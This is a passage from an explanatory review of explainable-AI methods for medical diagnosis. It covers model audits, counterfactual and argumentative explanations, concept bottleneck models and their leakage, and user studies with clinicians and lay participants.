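In the pneumonia example, suppose doctors consider the combination of fever and low oxygen critical. Without those two findings, only the cough remains, and it does not guarantee the diagnosis, so the first model's diagnosis is aligned. A model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone with a cough would reach the same diagnosis, but the case would be misaligned.

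Sonna and Grastien tried this on three public datasets with a small neural network, logistic regression, and a classifier they name after its training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They had no list of critical symptoms from clinicians, so they searched the training data for combinations of findings that occurred only in positive cases.

| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Mental health |
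|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 569 tumours | 303 patients | 1,242 survey responses |
| Critical property | Few concave points on the cell nuclei and low texture values | Woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured on fluoroscopy (a moving X-ray) | Five survey answers |
| Critical cases | 180 | 37 | 16 |
| Misclassified | None | None | Not audited |
| SGD | About 14% aligned | Over 94% aligned | Not audited |
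| Neural network | Less aligned than SGD | About 86% aligned | Not audited |

The lack of misclassified cases is not surprising, because the critical cases came from the training data, where every case with the critical property had a positive label. The difference between the models for heart disease is also small, with about two misaligned patients out of 37 for SGD and five for the neural network.

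The breast cancer result is more striking because the models nearly always had a sufficient reason that did not involve the critical property. Sonna and Grastien suggest that their data preparation may explain the contrast with heart disease. They split the breast cancer measurements into high and low at the median, but used thresholds based on clinical knowledge for the heart data. They did not test this explanation thoroughly, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

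They did not audit the mental health data because 16 cases were too few, but they counted which features appeared in the explanations of positive cases. The most common feature was being a US citizen for two of the models and medical coverage for the neural network. The label in this dataset records whether people had sought treatment, so the models had learned to predict who gets care rather than who is ill. A clinician who saw "US citizen" in the explanation of a mental health diagnosis would have good reason to ask what the model was predicting.

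### What counts as aligned

If a patient has the critical symptoms and a scan that also proves the disease, a model that can diagnose from either fails the audit's strict definition of alignment, because the scan alone is a sufficient reason that doesn't include the symptoms. Doctors would normally welcome the extra evidence. Sonna and Grastien recognise this problem and propose a relaxed criterion, under which one critical explanation is enough.

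The procedure, at least as printed, is also more lenient than the definition. Because it sets aside all the critical findings at once, it detects only explanations that contain none of them. Suppose fever with low oxygen is critical, and take the second pneumonia model, for which low oxygen is enough. Its only explanation leaves out fever, so by definition the case is misaligned. But with both findings set aside, the decision could change, and the case would then count as aligned. If the experiments used this procedure, the true shares of aligned cases could be lower than those in the table.

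A hospital might care more about the simpler question of whether the model could ever clear a patient who has the critical symptoms. To answer it, a program would fix those symptoms and vary all the other findings. The second pneumonia model would pass because it raises the alarm for everyone with low oxygen, with or without a fever. It would fail the relaxed criterion because its explanation never contains both findings, although it would miss no patient who has both.

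### Critical symptoms inferred from data

A combination that occurs only in positive cases is not necessarily a reason for a diagnosis. If it has no exceptions among 37 patients, its true exception rate could still be as high as about 8%, which is too high for a finding that is supposed to be sufficient for a diagnosis. Sonna and Grastien write that rules taken from data need careful validation, but in their discussion they treat the combinations as the ones clinicians rely on.

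The breast cancer result is also in doubt because its labels seem to be reversed. The dataset is usually described as having 357 benign and 212 malignant tumours, but 357 cases are counted as positive in the audit. Nuclei with few concave points also suggest a benign tumour, since the nuclei of cancer cells tend to be larger and more irregular. The "critical symptoms" of breast cancer therefore seem to be signs that the patient does not have it. The heart disease labels may be reversed as well, because finding no affected vessels usually counts against the disease. The procedure would run the same way with reversed labels and its output would not reveal the mistake, though a pathologist asked to approve the list of critical symptoms would probably have noticed it.

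Sonna and Grastien did not show the explanations to clinicians. The evidence on similar formats is only moderately encouraging. Clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues and by Röber and colleagues tended to prefer importance scores to rules. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* describes the question of which types of explanation clinicians value most as a gap in current knowledge. Preferences would not show whether a list of sufficient findings helps clinicians catch errors, a benefit that has so far been argued but not demonstrated.

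### What would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the patient's data for the prediction to change. Methods usually look for the smallest such change:

find the x′ closest to x for which Δ(x′) ≠ Δ(x)

For the patient with fever, low oxygen and a cough, the first pneumonia model's output would fall to 0.40 without the fever. This is below the alarm threshold of 0.5, so one counterfactual explanation is "without the fever, there would be no alarm". Low oxygen gives another, since the output would be 0.30 without it. Removing only the cough would not stop the alarm, so the cough gives no such explanation. In the second model, the output without the fever would be 0.50, which still triggers the alarm. Counterfactuals therefore also distinguish the two models that SHAP scores alike.

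A counterfactual must change at least one finding in every abductive explanation of the decision, because those findings guarantee the decision if they all stay the same. Counterfactuals are often easier to compute, since the program needs to find only one patient with a different decision, whereas an abductive explanation requires proof that no patient with those findings would get a different decision. With 22 two-valued features, there are only 22 single changes and 231 pairs to try first. This ease of computation may help explain why counterfactuals are popular with developers. The review *Imaginative Thought* reports at least several hundred algorithms for generating them.

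Those algorithms can disagree because "closest" has no fixed meaning when features have different units. Suppose a model's output for a patient is 0.52, and it would fall below 0.5 if her potassium were 0.3 mmol/L lower or if she were four years younger. Which change is smaller depends on how the developer weighs potassium against age. That choice determines which explanation the doctor reads, much as the choice of reference patient does for SHAP.

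### Changes that are impossible or leave the disease in place

Nobody can become four years younger, so the patient cannot act on that explanation. It may still help the doctor, who learns that the patient is close to the threshold and that age made the difference. Developers can stop the software from changing fixed features such as age, but it is harder to exclude impossible combinations, such as a normal estimate of kidney function with the same high creatinine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on clinical cases, argues that a counterfactual may not be clinically useful if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification.

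A counterfactual can also mislead when the change it describes is possible. Paracetamol could stop the first pneumonia model's alarm without curing the pneumonia, whereas antibiotics that cleared the infection would in time remove both findings and lower the output to 0.10. The theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl captures this difference with the idea of an intervention. An intervention sets one thing and lets its consequences follow, but a counterfactual algorithm normally just edits an entry in the patient's record.

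An explanation phrased with "if" invites a causal reading even more than a bar chart does. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a system that flags a risk of sepsis and names low blood pressure as the leading factor. A drug might have lowered the patient's blood pressure, but the clinician is tempted to conclude that sepsis did, which is plausible and would make treatment more urgent. If told that there would have been no alarm with normal blood pressure, the clinician might also expect that raising the pressure would deal with the danger.

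The counterfactual about fever is still true of the model, and a doctor can use it as a warning. If the absence of fever is enough to stop the alarm, the model may well miss patients who took paracetamol before coming to the clinic. This is the functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues hope for.

*Beyond Accuracy* separates a language model's ability to cite findings that support its current answer from its ability to name a realistic change that would make another diagnosis more appropriate. A model may have the first ability without the second, so testing the first does not test the second. Rewording the patient's note tests neither. The change must alter a clinical fact in a direction that makes medical sense.

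### Who likes counterfactuals

People's ratings of counterfactuals depend on the decision being explained. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated several types of explanation in different scenarios. Counterfactuals came second to last overall for being sufficient and understandable. They were among the most popular explanations for a refused loan, perhaps because learning what income would have been enough gives an applicant something to aim for. In the medical scenario, participants responded well to contrastive explanations, which compare the decision with a different outcome that has a different cause, much as a doctor compares diagnoses.

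Patients may like counterfactuals more than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. This fits the loan result, since patients often want to know what they could change. It also makes the causal mistake more worrying, because the readers who like counterfactuals most are probably the least able to tell which changes would treat the disease. The QCancer experiments also showed that satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding.

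Doctors have been less enthusiastic about counterfactuals, including most of those in the two interview studies that compared counterfactuals with importance scores. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated AI-generated explanations of 50 cases on seven aspects, and counterfactual reasoning received the lowest average, 1.77 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. However, they rated only one system, so the low score may only mean that its counterfactuals were bad.

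### Reasons put as arguments

Doctors often defend a diagnosis by giving reasons for it and against the alternatives. Argumentation, a field of AI, represents such reasoning as arguments that support or attack one another, and determines which to accept. For example, jerking limbs suggest an epileptic seizure, but people who faint can also jerk briefly, which weakens the argument for a seizure. The method suits medicine because new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion without anyone having to start again.

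*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version on patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological origin. These patients often have no symptoms by the time a doctor sees them, and no single symptom is enough to make the diagnosis.

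The researchers built a Bayesian network that links risk factors, the three diagnoses and symptoms through 36 variables. They trained it on questionnaires about 300 patients and 32 letters from a German epilepsy clinic. They then used LIME and a counterfactual algorithm to select features, and inserted the features into fixed sentences. The examples below are invented but follow the same patterns.

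| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Because he bit his tongue and was confused afterwards, he most likely had an epileptic seizure. |
| Counterfactual | If he had turned pale and recovered within seconds, he would most likely have fainted. |
| Exclusion | Because he was lying down and did not turn pale, a faint can most likely be ruled out. |

The counterfactual and exclusion explanations each had a second sentence for the remaining diagnosis. None of the three explanations included an argument against the system's own conclusion, though such an argument might help a doctor notice an error.

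Eight physicians from two epilepsy departments each read ten real cases. They made and explained their own diagnosis, then rated the three explanations from 1 to 5. They found the attribution sentences significantly more comprehensible and plausible than the other two types, though all three were at least moderately comprehensible. They rated the completeness of the attribution sentences as moderate and that of the other two as rather low, even though the other two contained more information. Most physicians gave all three low scores when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

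The attribution sentences may have had an unfair advantage. If LIME's top two features were not on a list medical experts had drawn up for the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less important features that were. They describe this step only for the attribution sentences. The replacement makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the network. If the network had relied mainly on a patient's age, the sentence might have cited his bitten tongue instead, and the doctor would not have learned that age mattered.

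### How the specialists explained their own diagnoses

When the physicians wrote their own explanations, they most often described the case as typical of the disease. The second most common approach was to rule out the other diagnoses, and the third was to list symptoms. Many explanations combined two of these approaches. One physician wrote, in effect, that the history and the seizure were typical and that nothing suggested another diagnosis.

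So the physicians often excluded other diagnoses in their own explanations, but gave low ratings to the system's attempts to do the same. The number of features may be part of the reason. A specialist who writes that nothing suggests a faint has considered the whole case, whereas the system tried to rule out a faint with two features, in a field where isolated symptoms are known to be unreliable. The system also had no way to express the specialists' favourite reason, that the case was typical. ("Typical" is brief because the colleague who reads it has a similar illness script and can fill in the details. A nurse or a patient could not.)

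In interviews afterwards, the physicians gave two main reasons for not wanting to reuse the explanations. No one had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was, so they did not feel able to trust them. They also objected that every case came with the same types of argument, even though difficult cases need fuller explanations than obvious ones. Some asked for more information, such as graphics or statistics about similar patients, but others feared being overloaded. One suggestion was to give less experienced doctors more detail.

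Liedeker and colleagues conclude that explanations more specific to the case would serve doctors better. This is plausible, but the study could not show whether any of the explanations would improve a diagnosis, because the physicians made their diagnoses before seeing them. The physicians also had little need for help, since all of them chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. A general emergency doctor seeing the same patients might have more use for an explanation that mentions a bitten tongue, but would be less able to tell when that was the wrong finding to focus on.

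## Models that diagnose through clinical concepts

In the epilepsy study, the software put reasons into sentences after the network had already produced a diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first identifies clinical concepts, such as an irregular border on a mole, and then derives the diagnosis from them. The symptom layers of the depression detectors work similarly on text. With images, the doctor can compare each concept with the patient's skin or X-ray and correct the model if it has missed something.

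### Two steps and a correction

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, write the structure as

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The concept encoder g, usually a deep neural network, converts x into a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each concept. The task predictor f, often logistic regression, converts the list into the diagnosis y.

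Suppose a model looks for three concepts in a photograph of a mole and calculates

z = 1.5 × asymmetry + 1.0 × irregular border + 2.0 × several colours − 2.5

The model converts z into a probability of melanoma with the same formula as the heart-attack regression. The encoder detects the asymmetry and the irregular border but misses the colours, so z is 0 and the probability is 50%. A dermatologist who sees brown, black and blue in the mole changes the value for "several colours" from 0 to 1. This raises z to 2.0 and the probability to 88%.

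In general, the user replaces the list g(x) with a corrected list c̃, and the model recalculates the diagnosis as f(c̃). Researchers call this correction an intervention, although it is not a medical one. A clinic that orders a biopsy when the probability is 10% or higher would order one for this mole with or without the correction. But if the encoder had found none of the three concepts, adding the colours would have raised the probability from 8% to 38%.

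The dermatologist can also use the weights to answer "what if" questions. Without the irregular border, for example, the corrected probability would be 73%. SHAP scores could not show how the two pneumonia models would respond to such a change. Only f is readable in this way, however. Nobody can follow how the encoder classified the border as irregular, so the dermatologist has to look at the border to check.

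Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, g learns from photographs with concept labels, and f learns separately from the annotators' labels, so f's training doesn't include g's mistakes. In sequential training, developers train g first and then train f on its outputs, which lets f give less weight to a concept that g detects badly. In joint training, developers train both parts together to minimise a weighted sum of the concept and diagnosis errors. Because g can reduce this sum by adjusting its concept values in whatever way helps the diagnosis, the values may stop meaning what their names suggest.

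### Concepts applied after training

Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also explain predictions through concepts, but they work on a network that developers have already trained without any. To obtain a vector for "irregular border", a developer collects some photographs of moles with irregular borders and some without. The developer runs them all through the network, records the numbers that one of its layers produces, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector v is at right angles to the dividing line and points towards the irregular borders. The network's sensitivity to the concept for one image is then

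S = ∇h(a) · v

where a stands for the layer's numbers for that image, h is the melanoma score that the rest of the network computes from them, and ∇h(a) shows how the score responds to a small change in each number. If the layer had only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and ∇h(a) = (2, −1), S would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A small shift towards "irregular border" would therefore raise the melanoma score. The share of melanoma images with a positive S serves as a global explanation.

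This method is still post-hoc. A positive S shows that the score would rise if the layer's numbers moved in the vector's direction. It does not show that the network detected an irregular border in this mole or based its diagnosis on one. The vector may also represent another difference between the two groups of photographs, such as the camera used. A dermatologist who disagrees has no concept value to correct, because the network does not calculate its diagnosis from one.

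### Costly labels and missing concepts

A concept bottleneck model usually needs training images with a label for every concept. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that annotating m concepts costs m times as much as annotating one. SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, has labels for 48 concepts on each of 3,230 images, or about 155,000 judgements. Because such datasets are scarce, researchers use the same few repeatedly. In a count of 123 papers since 2020, 72 used a dataset of birds and 15 used SkinCon.

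The labels can also be wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues describe SkinCon's labels as noisy and partly subjective. The larger chest X-ray dataset CheXpert has the same problems and also lacks values for findings that the radiologist's report did not mention. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) combines annotations from four sources, which gives developers more labels but does not remove errors that the sources share.

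One such error concerns redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) found that among patients with the same disease, SkinCon's annotators had marked redness less often on dark skin. A concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images. Correction by a clinician may not help, because the clinician may not see the redness in the photograph either.

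A simulation by Skirzyński and colleagues shows how much it matters which concepts a person can correct. They trained models to sort pictures of imaginary robots into two types by their body parts. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's brought 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

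Even a complete set of correct labels would not be enough if the list of concepts were too short. *DermKG* (2026) observes that no concept model can separate diseases that share the same description. This limits a model much more when it must name the exact disease than when it must name only the broad category. Seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble melanoma, might be asymmetrical, have an irregular border and contain several colours. The invented model would return 88% for it, and correcting the concept values could not lower that figure, because all three are already right. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) notes that clinicians may also respond to subtle cues in an image when every individual feature looks benign.

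Skirzyński and colleagues measured this problem with the robots, since they had set the true rule themselves. An ordinary neural network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept model with the right list of concepts classified 84.5% correctly at first and 92% after the researchers corrected every concept value. They then gave a model the concepts that annotators might have listed after seeing only six of the ten foot shapes. With every value corrected, it reached 85.7%. It correctly classified about 92% of the robots with those six shapes but only 77% of the others, because it had no concepts for the other four shapes and so no one could mark them as present.

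### Wrong concepts behind a right diagnosis

A model can detect the wrong concepts and still reach the right diagnosis. If a mole has an irregular border and several colours, but the encoder detects asymmetry instead of the irregular border, the invented model returns 73% rather than 62%. The patient gets the same biopsy, and a test of diagnostic accuracy would not reveal the mistake. But a doctor may write the false finding in the record, or notice the mistake and have reason to trust the model less.

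Such mistakes are probably common even with good encoders. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a skin model with doctors. The model got 91% of its concept values right, but with 22 concepts per image, that still meant about two mistakes per image on average.

*ReCAP* (2026) tries to reduce these errors by acquiring one concept at a time and stopping when the diagnosis is certain enough. Using fewer concepts leaves fewer chances for a detection error. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead ties each concept to a region of the image, so that the user can check where the model found it. This should help when a model mistakes a hair for a streak of pigment, but it helps less when the model marks the right region and misjudges what is there.

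### More concepts than anyone can read

Developers can avoid the cost of labels by using software to generate the concepts, but the resulting lists can contain thousands. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows explanations from several such models. One model identifies a bird partly by the absence of a "large black spider," and its explanation sums 530 other concepts in a single line. Another model's explanation lists "kramer" and "flea" among the top reasons, followed by a single line for 4,091 other concepts.

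The paper's own model does better on a melanoma. The concept that contributes most is irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders, at +5.0, followed by the absence of uniform light-brown pigment with smooth borders, at +1.03. The 68 unlisted concepts add up to 0.0. A dermatologist could follow this explanation, although the first concept combines colour, symmetry and border. A doctor who agreed about the border but not the symmetry would not know whether to switch the concept off.

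In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) select a short list from a large pool of unnamed patterns. They start with a black-box classifier and a small concept model that imitates it. In each round, they find the cases on which the two disagree most and add the pattern that best accounts for the difference. Software then names the selected patterns, and the researchers recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands. Across eight datasets, including one of skin lesions, they report accuracy close to the black box's with far fewer concepts than other methods that need no labels. A short list still takes time to check. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, and even 32 would be a lot for a dermatologist to check during a short appointment.

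### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose joint training has given a different skin model a weight of 10 for asymmetry and a constant of −8.5. Consider two asymmetrical moles that have none of the model's other concepts, one bleeding and one not. The encoder has learned to give asymmetry a value of 0.95 if such a mole is bleeding and 0.75 if it is not. The screen shows "asymmetry: present" for both, but the probability of melanoma is 73% for the bleeding mole and 27% for the other. Bleeding is not on the list of concepts, so the doctor cannot tell why the probabilities differ.

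Leakage also interferes with corrections. If the doctor confirms the asymmetry by setting its value to 1, the probability rises to 82% for both moles. The second mole's probability triples even though the doctor only agreed with the model, because the new value erased the hidden information about bleeding.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define separate measures for leakage about the diagnosis and leakage about other concepts. Both rest on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's value for it and Y the diagnosis, the model leaks information about the diagnosis when

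I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, knowing whether a mole is asymmetrical says less about melanoma than knowing whether its value is 0.95 or 0.75.

Skirzyński and colleagues found strong signs of leakage when software had supplied the concept labels. One robot model's accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when they corrected every concept. To find out why, they rounded each model's own concept values to "present" or "absent". This changed none of the models' answers about which concepts were present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had therefore relied on the exact values and not just on the concepts. The researchers saw the same fall on two real datasets. A hospital could run this rounding test on a product without any new concept labels.

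### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it, as most want to do. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts must ignore useful evidence. In the example, a model without leakage would treat the bleeding mole and the other one alike. Few people would accept that loss of accuracy for a more readable model.

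He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The hidden part of the model's values must contain the useful information that the concepts lack, and each concept must have its own separate part, so that correcting that concept leaves the hidden information intact. To encourage this, he penalizes the model during training for every wrong diagnosis it makes after all its concepts have been set to their true values. A model that receives "asymmetry = 1" for both moles can then distinguish them only if it has stored the information about bleeding somewhere else.

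His main experiment used photographs of birds and a deliberately short list of 22 concepts. One model could use only these concepts. A second, "leaky" model also had 500 unnamed values that could carry any information, and he trained it with a heavy penalty. The leaky model identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for the first model, and both detected the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also became more accurate as he corrected its concepts, so leakage does not necessarily prevent useful corrections.

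Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the leaky model is no less interpretable, at least by the usual measures. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. But the largest weights do not show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, which must be a good deal, since the model is 25 percentage points more accurate with them.

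He adds that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when the list is incomplete, with or without leakage. This seems wrong for the model without leakage. Its predictions may be poor, but they depend only on the concepts on the screen, so a doctor can see that bleeding did not affect them. In the leaky model, the unnamed values might represent bleeding, or a ruler that someone placed beside suspicious moles before photographing them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but replies that all neural networks share it. That is true, but a major reason to choose a concept model is the chance to notice shortcuts.

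A partial remedy would be to show the doctor how much of each prediction comes from the unnamed values, as the melanoma explanation does for its 68 unlisted concepts. If a model returned 88% and the named concepts accounted for almost none of it, the doctor would know that the explanation left out most of the reasons.

### Accuracy in medical systems

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses concepts a radiologist can see, such as areas of opacity or an enlarged heart. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines* presents MedCBR, which makes up for noisy or missing concept labels by having a language model write a report from each training image, its labels and a clinical guideline. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracy on medical images comparable to that of standard concept models,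 but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a concept model instead of a black box.

*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) makes that comparison for diagnosis coding. Hospitals assign standard codes to each admission for billing and statistics, and ShifaMind predicts which of the 50 most common clinical codes apply from doctors' discharge summaries. The researchers used 113,918 admissions and a list of 160 concepts, such as fever, low blood pressure and insulin. The table compares ShifaMind with LAAT, the best black box they tested, and with a plain concept bottleneck model built on the same language model as ShifaMind. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the 50 codes equally, while micro-F1 pools all decisions, so common codes count for more.

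| Model | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAAT (black box) | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.947 |
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.735 | 0.942 |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.372 | 0.699 |

ShifaMind and LAAT performed about equally well. The plain model did far worse, although its macro-F1 somewhat exaggerates the gap because Sved and Lu used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, which lowers the score of a model that tends to predict low probabilities.

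ShifaMind achieves its accuracy by dropping the strict bottleneck. It searches the summary for passages relevant to each concept, but then averages the results into 768 unnamed numbers and predicts the codes from those. A separate part of the network calculates the concept scores shown to the user, and the diagnosis doesn't depend on them. If a user changed "fever" from present to absent, the predicted codes would stay the same. The displayed scores therefore have the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation.

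Sved and Lu offer some evidence that the concepts still matter. When they deleted the words for the five concepts most closely associated with a diagnosis and reran the model, the probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. But many of the concepts, including diabetes, gout and asthma, are almost the names of the diagnoses. Deleting the word "diabetes" would presumably also lower the probability that any competent black-box model gives to that diagnosis. When they removed the concept search altogether, macro-F1 fell only to 0.689, so most of the accuracy does not depend on it. They acknowledge that they have not shown that each part of the search detects the concept it is named after, and that no clinician has tested the explanations.

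### Tests on 705 lay people

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether concepts help people make decisions. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. Each experiment used a model with six concepts and a logistic regression as f, and the researchers trained the model's two parts independently. The email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply, and the bird concepts included a white throat and a striped chest.

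The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no AI, the model's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts the participant could change. Each participant judged ten items. The model answered eight correctly and two incorrectly, and participants never learned whether their answers were correct. The five most accurate people in each condition received a £5 bonus.

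| Condition | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support beat no AI and did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, only the two kinds that included concepts significantly beat no AI, but neither significantly beat the AI's answer alone. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from the answer.

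The most encouraging result is that participants who saw the concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, while those who saw only the answer correctly judged 55%. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right. Showing the concepts therefore seems to have reduced overreliance without making people reject good advice, which the heatmaps in the respiratory-failure experiment did not achieve. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the bird experiment did not replicate it. When the model was wrong about a bird, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. Judging by their other figures, people without AI were right about roughly 69% of the same birds. That difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes.

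About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the birds). The others mostly used the feature as intended. With the birds, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. With the emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones. Changing a concept was associated with more accurate answers only for the birds, where people were right 88% of the time if they had changed something and 79% if they had not.

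When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never touched the concepts, accuracy in the last bird condition rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly better than the 79% with the answer alone, though only narrowly (p = 0.049). The exclusion makes the comparison unfair, because it removes the less active participants from only one group. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the result, since the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. It might still explain much of the bird result, because looking carefully probably helps more when the evidence is a striped chest than when it is the tone of an email.

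They also attribute the rise in accuracy mainly to participants better resisting the model's errors. Participants' accuracy rose more when the model was wrong, from 60% to 65%, than when it was right, from 89% to 91%. But participants saw four times as many right predictions as wrong ones, so on these rounded figures the right predictions account for 1.6 of the 2.6 percentage points gained overall.

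The concepts did not increase trust. In both experiments, participants who used the changeable concepts rated the system as less able to outperform a human novice than those who saw only the answer. This could be a good sign, since the model was wrong about a fifth of the items and its concepts were sometimes visibly wrong too.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people interact with them. These conditions are plausible, but the experiments do not test them separately. The bird task was less familiar than the email task, had clearer concepts, and used pictures instead of text. Any of these differences could explain the results.

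### Twelve dermatology experts

Furby and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten SkinCon images of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis. The model diagnosed seven correctly. All 12 participants saw the model's diagnosis and concepts and could adjust each concept with a slider. Half also saw heatmaps.

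The doctors were right 75% of the time without heatmaps and 82% with them, or 78% overall. They were equally accurate whether or not they had changed any concepts. Neither comparison was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six people in each group.

Seven of the 12 doctors adjusted concepts, making 93 changes. The researchers classified about half of these as corrections and the rest as attempts to explore how the model responded. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate or left their accuracy about the same, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Furby and colleagues infer that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. The doctors could not inspect those weights, as one could in the invented mole example, because this model's f was a small neural network.

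Furby and colleagues also suggest that adjusting concepts helped doctors trust the model appropriately. Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the images for which they adjusted concepts, close to its true accuracy of 70%, and on 82% of the others. But doctors may have adjusted concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis, which would also explain the lower agreement.

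The study's larger weakness, as Bogani and colleagues point out, is that it had no control groups in which doctors worked without AI, with only the model's answer, or with concepts they could not change. The results therefore cannot show whether the concepts, the corrections or the AI as a whole made any difference. If each diagnosis was a choice between the two conditions, the published figures imply that the doctors were right about 90% of the time when the model was right and about half the time when it was wrong. The doctors may have relied too much on the model, or the three images it got wrong may have been hard for everyone.

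A companion experiment, which did include groups without explanations, had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Showing the concepts raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with the accurate model and from 78% to 81% with the less accurate one. Players who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than those who could not. These figures are rough because each group had only 13 players.

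### Applying the lay results to diagnosis

The experiments with emails, birds and cards show that concepts can sometimes help people use a model's advice, but they are weak evidence of how much concepts would help a doctor. The participants in the bird experiment chose between two species using six concepts, whereas a doctor may have to consider dozens of diseases and many more concepts. The researchers also chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and checked the labels by hand. Medical photographs are often less clear, and when redness is hard to see on dark skin, its label may also be wrong.

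Skin diagnosis by a specialist may resemble the email task more than the bird task. Dermatologists know the diseases well, and whether a border counts as irregular is partly a matter of judgement. If Bogani and colleagues are right about when changeable concepts help, being able to change them would add little to the model's answer for a dermatologist. It might help a family doctor more, who sees melanoma rarely and is less sure of the diagnosis, provided the doctor can recognise the concepts well enough to correct them. Neither experiment tested anyone in that position.

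Reluctance to use the controls seems likely to carry over to the clinic. A third of the lay participants ignored them, even though they had a chance of a bonus and nothing else to do. Five of the 12 dermatology experts ignored them too. Doctors in a clinic might check more carefully because they have more at stake, but they also have less time for each patient.

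## Explanations in plain language written by language models

Few doctors have time to check 22 concept values for every patient, but anyone can read a sentence saying that a mole is suspicious because its border is irregular. A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can produce a paragraph of such reasons in seconds. People tend to like these paragraphs, and three experiments with doctors, medical students and lay people have tested whether reading them also improves diagnoses.

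### Two sources of the reasons

Some systems, including the depression detector DORIS, use a classifier to make the diagnosis and a language model to justify it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained their own classifiers to diagnose photographs of skin. They sent each diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, and instructed it only to explain the diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

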